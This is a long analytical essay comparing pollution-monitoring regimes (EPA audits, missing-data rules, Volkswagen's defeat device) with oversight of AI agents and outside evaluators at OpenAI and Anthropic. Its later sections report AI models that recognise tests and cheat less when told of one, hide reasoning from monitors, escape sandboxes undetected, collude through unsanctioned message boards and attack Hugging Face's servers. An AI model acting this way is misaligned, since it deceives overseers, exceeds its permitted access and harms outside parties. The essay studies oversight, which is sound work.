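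Every day the plant feeds the analyser gas of a known concentration. The reading is allowed to be off by up to 5 per cent of the analyser's span, which is roughly the range it is set up to measure. With a span of 1,000 parts per million (ppm), for example, a 500 ppm test gas must give a reading between 450 and 550. Every quarter the plant repeats the test at three concentrations. If the analyser fails a test, its readings don't count until the plant fixes it.

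These checks are good at catching an instrument that has drifted. They might miss a plant that dilutes the gas by letting fresh air into the sampling line, because the analyser itself would still be accurate.

Once or twice a year, therefore, testers put their own equipment in the same chimney and take readings alongside the plant's monitor. EPA calls this a relative accuracy test audit. The score is:

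relative accuracy = (average difference between the two instruments + an allowance for random variation) ÷ average reading on the testers' instrument

Suppose the testers' instrument averages 200 ppm, the plant's averages 190 ppm, and the allowance is 4 ppm. The score is the difference plus the allowance, divided by the testers' average: (10 + 4) ÷ 200, or 7 per cent. A plant that scores 7.5 per cent or less can wait a year for its next test instead of six months, so accurate monitors save money.

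The plant in this example would still have to correct its later readings, because its monitor reads low by more than random variation explains. It would multiply them by 1 + 10/190, which raises them by about 5 per cent and removes the plant's advantage from the error. If the monitor had read high, the plant would get no matching reduction and would have to fix the error itself.

The weak point is that the plant arranges the comparison test, so the testers have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Since a March 2011 rule, plants have had to use a testing body that meets certain standards of competence, as EPA's *Air Emissions Testing Body (AETB)* explains, but a competent tester isn't necessarily independent. ASTM's technical standard for testers, *Standard Practice for Competence of Air Emission Testing Bodies* (2016), doesn't cover accreditation or inspections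 by outside assessors.

EPA can publish the name of a testing body that gives incomplete or inaccurate information about itself and doesn't correct it. But that procedure starts with a complaint from the plant, which is unlikely to complain about a lenient tester.

Several things make up for this. The testers measure a physical quantity with a prescribed method, which leaves less room for a generous opinion than an audit report does. Plants have to give notice of the tests, so officials can watch. EPA also runs its own audits and receives data for every hour the plant runs, so a lenient tester would have to invent numbers that fit months of other readings.

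### What a missing hour costs

A dishonest operator might prefer to discard monitoring data rather than falsify it. Monitors do break down, so regulators can't treat every gap in the data as fraud. Part 75 instead requires the plant to fill each gap with a value that is usually higher than the true one.

How high the substitute value is depends on how reliable the monitor has been over the previous 8,760 hours of operation, which is a year for a plant that never stops. The rules for sulphur dioxide are in *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The last column of the table gives invented figures for a plant that normally emits about 100 ppm and whose monitor is out of service for three days.

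| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap | Example: three-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 150 ppm |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 170 ppm |
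| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | Same | 250 ppm |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | Same | 1,500 ppm |

If the plant keeps emitting 100 ppm during the gap, it has to record 150 and needs 50 per cent more allowances for those three days. If its data availability falls below 80 per cent, every missing hour counts as 1,500 ppm, 15 times what it really emitted. The plant pays whatever the reason for the gap, so nobody has to prove why the monitor stopped, and the operator's cheapest option is to keep it running.

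The rule doesn't always remove the gain from switching off a monitor. A plant whose monitor is available 95 per cent of the time can lose 438 hours of data a year, and it fills gaps of up to a day with the average of the readings on either side. An operator who knew that the next six hours would be unusually dirty could switch the monitor off and record the average of the cleaner hours instead. The operator could also gain from a longer gap if the equipment that removes sulphur had failed and the plant was emitting 1,500 ppm.

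Part 75 partly closes that loophole by requiring plants with pollution controls to show that the controls were working before they can use the lower substitute values, but those records also come from the plant. Still, an operator who regularly used the loophole would leave a pattern of short gaps in the hourly data, which EPA could investigate.

A similar rule would be easy to write for the purchasing agent. If the log went missing for a day, the company would have to treat all of that day's payments (about 430) as exceptions and have people check each one. If this kept happening, the agent would lose the right to pay without approval. The rule would give managers, who now have little reason to care about a broken log, a strong reason to keep it working.

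A power station should have a reading for every hour it operates, so a missing one is obvious. But an agent's log has no fixed number of entries, so deleted exceptions go unnoticed unless somebody compares the log with outside records.

Choosing the substitute value would also be harder in some cases. A chimney's maximum emissions depend on the fuel, and the purchasing agent is not supposed to pay more than £10,000 at a time. It is much less clear what value to substitute for an hour in which an agent might have leaked customers' data.

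### China's readings and the view from space

Penalties for gaps in the data don't help when the readings are false. China's coal-fired power stations, which also have continuous monitors, had to meet stricter sulphur dioxide limits from July 2014. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared monitor readings from plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai with satellite measurements, which the plants couldn't alter.

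After the deadline, the concentrations that plants reported fell by 13.9 per cent. The satellites also recorded a decline, but on average it was only about half as large.

The plants did not necessarily invent half of the improvement, because the satellite and the monitors measured different things. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air over an area, including what comes from factories and household stoves. If power stations cut their emissions by 14 per cent and nobody else changed anything, the total would fall by less than 14 per cent. The monitors measured concentration in the chimney, so a plant that burned more coal could report cleaner gas and still emit nearly as much sulphur dioxide as before.

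More suspiciously, the plants' readings matched the satellite data least well where the new limits were toughest. Plants there had the most to gain from false readings. Karplus and colleagues treated misreporting as a possible explanation but did not claim to have proved it. I would expect real cuts in pollution in those areas to show up clearly in the satellite data, but satellites are also worse at measuring small amounts of pollution, which could explain the weaker match.

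The satellite comparison can only raise doubts about a region as a whole. Regulators can use the American tests to identify which plant to fine, because the testers' probe sits in the same chimney as the plant's.

In 2017 a court in the Chinese city of Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had tampered with air-quality stations by stuffing cotton into the intakes to lower the readings. The stations measured the city's air, not power plant emissions, but the motive was similar, since officials' careers can depend on the readings.

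Giving the stations to outside firms doesn't necessarily solve this. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities whose air-quality stations are run by firms the cities didn't choose. The choice of firm was unrelated to the city's economy or environment, and firms didn't work in their home cities. But cities could buy other things from the firm that ran their monitors, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed such a contract. A reform of the system affected these purchases where officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older.

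The drop alone doesn't prove that firms altered readings, because a city might have bought something that cleaned the air, but the age pattern makes that less likely. The pattern also suggests a gap in the Gujarat reforms, which assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees. A plant that can't pay its auditor for a good report may still be able to hire the auditor's firm for other work.

### Days when nobody measures

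None of this justifies going back to occasional measurement. Some American air-quality stations run only once every three, six or 12 days, on a schedule anyone can predict, according to the EPA's inspector general (EPA OIG, 2025). In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellites to measure air quality on the other days.

Zou studied areas where ground stations measured air pollution only one day in six. Satellite readings, taken on both monitored and unmonitored days, showed significantly worse air on days when the stations were off. The difference came from people briefly reducing pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

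The average gap was small, at 1.6 per cent according to an article quoted in Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*, but it was larger in areas with a lot of mining or with paper and lumber mills. The study is still good evidence for continuous monitoring of AI agents. A yearly audit on a known date leaves predictable periods unmeasured, as does a station that runs every sixth day, and continuous monitoring avoids this flaw. Surprise visits would also help, though they would still leave most days unmeasured.

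Continuous monitoring only helps if the operator can't switch the monitor off unnoticed. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air. They compared the times when monitors were off with the days when the same governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer readings on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in their readings in 14 metropolitan areas.

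Most monitors passed. But local governments, unlike power stations, don't have to fill every gap in their data with a punishingly high number, so they can benefit when a monitor fails on a highly polluted day.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

A city needs a calendar to know when someone is measuring. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked it out for themselves.

Regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds so that results from different cars are comparable. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect these tests. It used the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test and cut them back on the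 road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable equipment in the back of three cars, ran a probe into each exhaust pipe and drove around California. They drove one car to Seattle and back.

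Their report came out in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly at or below the limit, so the equipment was evidently working properly. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested in a California government laboratory.

The engineers had shown that the cars behaved differently on the road, but they hadn't proved that Volkswagen was cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated.

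The EPA said at the time that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Its first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

The laboratory tests missed the cheating even when a government ran them. California's testers were independent of Volkswagen and used their own instruments, but this didn't help because the car's software could recognise a laboratory test. The researchers found the excess emissions because they measured the cars in normal use.

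This partly supports monitoring, which also covers normal use. But if Volkswagen had run the monitoring, the readings might have come from the same engine computer that was hiding the emissions. The portable equipment sampled the exhaust directly, so it didn't rely on data from the car. Without regulators who could keep new models off the market, Volkswagen could have gone on blaming the driving conditions. The European Union now requires road tests with portable equipment as well as laboratory tests for new car models.

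### AI models that suspect a test

AI models can also notice that someone is testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published evidence of this on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of cases in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

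The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. The 96 per cent figure comes from a test, so it doesn't show how often the model suspects one during real work. Volkswagen's cheating depended on telling tests apart from ordinary driving, and a model that suspected a test nearly all the time in both settings would have no good way to behave better only when tested.

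There is some evidence that the suspicion can change what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a related Anthropic model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

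An evaluator who announced the test would therefore have seen about a fifth of the cheating. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and the post describes its results as very tentative. But cheating fell when the test was announced, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for evidence that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined test transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with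 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. That is a fair complaint. A regulator who knew that a car's software had noticed the laboratory in 43 per cent of tests would want to know what came out of the exhaust.

Continuous monitoring can also be weaker when agents know they are being watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew a program was monitoring them. Monitoring programs often rely on that reasoning to determine what an agent is trying to do.

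AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one in six runs overall. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

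These results come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of a laboratory test would use a copy of the company's systems, with made-up suppliers and invoices so neat that the agent might recognize the test. The equivalent of a road test would be harder to recognize. An evaluator could register as an ordinary supplier, send a few faulty invoices among the week's 3,000 real ones, and check its own bank account to see which ones the agent paid, without relying on the company's log.

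The West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to run their test, because anyone can get a car and drive it. But an evaluator who sent a company false invoices to test its agent without permission would be committing fraud. So someone at the company would have to agree to the test and keep it secret from the people who run the agent, or a regulator would need the power to order it.

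## Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders need an AI company's permission to read its internal logs or test its unreleased models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, gave some of this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. At OpenAI, METR staff helped establish how hundreds of the company's agents came to attack another company's computers. At Anthropic, METR reviewed the company's judgement that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both companies already had automated monitoring, and both had a say in what METR could see and publish.

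### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave one another messages through shared internal software. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

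These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the three outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators found that the agents had divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others, to get results that would help the rest, ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

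The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. An operator therefore can't count on one agent to report another.

### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, before the July board. Agents had therefore been communicating without permission for five to ten weeks before the attack began. On 26 June, agents also gained administrator access to the internal software that carried the messages.

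The July board was still receiving entries on 19 July, 11 days after its first message. Activity had dropped sharply by then, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues didn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI's own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July, the last day the investigators covered.

OpenAI had transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and many agents discussed the cheating openly. A simple text search later found about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The search was easy only because people knew by then what to look for. Still, OpenAI had recorded the cheating far better than it had detected it, so keeping more logs would have done little to stop the attack.

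It isn't clear from the investigation whether the monitoring raised no alarm or raised one that nobody acted on. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

A monitor that reads one agent's log at a time may miss what several agents do together. Suppose the purchasing company runs 50 copies of its agent. One copy looks up the number of a real delivery note, and another uses that number to get a false invoice through three-way matching. Each log looks routine, so only someone who reads both will see the problem.

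### Three people for six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, which is METR's standard policy, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the general scope and terms.

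The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data and wait for staff to supply it. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. The investigators' understanding changed a great deal over the two further visits, as they received more data:

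| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity | What the investigators could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 30% | How agents reasoned about rules and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly over 90% | The order of events, the large joint projects, and how many agents joined the attack |

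After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues drafted a report and warned in it that they didn't know how complete their data was. They had received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting the rest would have taken a lot more time.

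The investigators then estimated that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at about 30 per cent, and invited the investigators back to study a larger set. If OpenAI had stopped at the second visit, the public would have had a report based on only that share of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for going further, which the published terms did not require.

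The investigators corrected some mistakes using the larger set. For example, they had thought a word that kept appearing on the board meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent handing out the assignments.

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour but doesn't reliably show what was typical. The final set came from a simple search for agents that had used the board, similar to one the investigators had outlined.

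They tested whether that set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. This resembles comparing the purchasing agent's payment log with a bank statement, except that OpenAI supplied both records. Hugging Face's server records would have been more like the bank statement, but they could have covered only the attack, not the weeks of messages before it.

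OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. Agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out other changes they had missed.

### Using the suspects' model to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so three people couldn't read them all. They gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran the other 5 per cent or so of the agents under investigation.

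These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. The analysis agents were also too credulous. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries made the agents look more honest or better organised than they were. An early automated search for deception also missed examples that a later, more specific search found.

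The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. The model had, after all, cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted. The investigators checked samples of its work by hand, but they often had to rely on what the model told them because excerpts made little sense without the long exchanges around them.

None of this proves that sharing a model caused the errors, because the investigators didn't repeat the analysis with another company's model, which might have been just as easy to mislead. But sharing a model left the analysis with little technical independence from the agents. A rival developer's model would have made a useful comparison, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

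An auditor of the purchasing agent could easily make a similar mistake. If the agent's log contains the explanation "supplier confirmed new bank details", an AI auditor may repeat it as fact. Someone needs to look for the confirmation itself or call the supplier.

The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also thought the work would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. The speed and volume argument for automated monitoring therefore applies to outside investigators too. They will have to use automation, and they will need time to check its output.

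### Were the terms too narrow?

The agreement left out much of what Hugging Face or a regulator would want to know. The investigators could not assess the safeguards, how far the break-in had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned repairs would work. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The purchasing company would impose a similar limit if it let an outsider trace the stolen £200,000 but not examine the program that failed to hold the payment. The outsider could explain the theft well, but nobody would learn whether it could happen again.

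OpenAI published its post-mortem on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. The post-mortem drew partly on the investigators' work, but they hadn't seen it before publication and couldn't confirm its contents. A casual reader could easily have assumed that the investigators had approved it.

The redactions seem to have done less damage. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

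Their motives are a more serious concern. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. METR doesn't take a fee, but it depends on developers to invite it back, much as auditors in Gujarat's old system had to please a factory to get their next fee. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, although they are still subject to it.

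The investigators argue that early access justified accepting the terms. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, so they could question the people doing the work and ask for data while staff were still collecting it. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". An investigator who insisted on ideal terms might have been given no access.

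Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that outside groups should investigate open questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks people are too quick to talk about outsiders "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If the evidence were published, other companies could copy what works, scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies.

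The Hugging Face report meets much of that standard. The investigators explained where their data came from, how many messages they couldn't trace, and how their AI analysts went wrong. They didn't publish their prompts or code, so nobody can fully repeat the analysis. But readers can still use the published evidence to disagree with the investigators.

Cotra is probably right that the science is immature, but that is a weak reason for leaving the safeguards out of the investigation. An investigator could use existing methods to find out whether an alarm went off in May and who saw it. The investigators' better defence is that OpenAI might not have agreed to a wider investigation.

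METR, an outside AI safety group, later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### A fourth incident at Anthropic

Anthropic also had incidents, and it found one of them while preparing files for METR. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

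Anthropic had found the three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

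The search of 481 million transcripts shows what an operator's own automation can do, since no outside auditor could have read that many. But the original search had a gap that nobody noticed until someone had to assemble records for an outsider. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have found it eventually, but having to hand over the records gave staff a reason to ask whether they had all of them.

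The larger search also relied on Claude to review transcripts of Claude. It found the cases Anthropic already knew about, which is a useful test, but the OpenAI investigators' experience is a reason for some caution about the result.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

Anthropic also publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The second, published in August 2026, covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarizes the main changes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap it had previously missed, which lasted 11 months, in an automated safety filter.

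Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which might catch errors in the argument but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

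On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

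Suppose the purchasing company's managers say their agent is unlikely to bankrupt the company, because it is honest and a monitor watches it. A reviewer agrees that bankruptcy is unlikely, but only because the agent can't pay more than £10,000 at a time. If the managers then raised the limit to £10 million, the reviewer would no longer have a reason to agree.

AI models have no such fixed limit, and their abilities grow with almost every release. A rating that depends on weak abilities can therefore go out of date in months, even if the safeguards remain as good. This makes METR's reasons more useful than the rating to anyone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's monitoring. A one-line audit opinion, like those companies get on their accounts, would have recorded only that METR agreed.

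METR's doubts about the monitoring came partly from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't examine the examples to check this judgment. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it.

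The reviewers worked only from the private version of Anthropic's report, didn't repeat any of the tests, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It didn't remove anything, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. But the veto still matters, because the public might never have learned about a review that Anthropic blocked.

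METR had been willing to disagree with Anthropic earlier in the year. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report's section on automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. It published both its original and updated reviews so readers could see what had changed.

### What an assessor may see, and what it may tell

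On 14 October, METR set out a new approach to risk assessment that combines deep access to a company's information with a right to tell readers what is missing from the published results. The company can still remove confidential material, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR can disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

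Anthropic announced the next day that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' access. It had recently signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It also thinks that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

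The team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). An auditor of the purchasing agent with equivalent access could search the payment system directly, without asking the finance director for an export. METR's October review of the misalignment section still followed the older terms because METR had agreed to the review before the announcement.

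The new terms were put to a hard test on 5 November, when METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

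METR had far more information this time, including the private risk report and extensive other internal data. But readers saw much less of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

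Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the redactions are arguably in the public interest, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk METR was assessing. But they leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which Cotra wanted to avoid. The right to disclose that material was redacted is still useful, because a reader who knows that most of the key evidence is missing can place less weight on the conclusion or ask for a second evaluator to see the same material.

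The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report said AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

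METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so this was not fraud. But only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

### Access that the company can withdraw

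Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this access in September and compared it to the way some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison is badly wrong because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. He may be right, but such strict rules could leave very few people able to do the work, as Brundage and colleagues feared. METR's later publications are some evidence that the ties haven't made it deferential to the companies. It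 criticised Anthropic's argument in October and told readers about the redactions in November, though nobody can tell what a less connected evaluator would have written.

His point about staffing is harder to answer. Six people can't examine much of a company that searched 481 million transcripts in a single investigation. They will need to choose a few questions and rely heavily on AI analysis, which brings the problems that Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help, particularly if they sometimes repeated one another's work.

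Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government bank supervisor, who has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's invitation. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't order Anthropic to fix its monitoring or delay a model, and it works inside the company with Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic withdrew that access after a critical report, METR could tell the public, but it would need a law or a regulator to get back in.

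## What AI laws and agreements keep separate, and what they leave to the operator

Few rules would have required Anthropic or OpenAI to let in an outside evaluator. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, but the promise doesn't specify who may do the audits. The European Union's AI Act is far more detailed, yet it lets the developers of most high-risk systems certify their own systems. New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published one.

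### The White House accord, layer by layer

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The one-page text creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced, or frontier, models.

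**Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It looks for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and tries to stop models from hacking into other systems. This covers recording events and detecting and stopping breaches. It makes sense to leave these tasks to the company, because no outsider could stop an agent quickly enough. Monitoring during training also makes sense, since that is when OpenAI's agents first used unsanctioned message boards.

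An internal team tests whether monitoring and detection work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes the team as "empowered", but a team can find a problem and still be overruled. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

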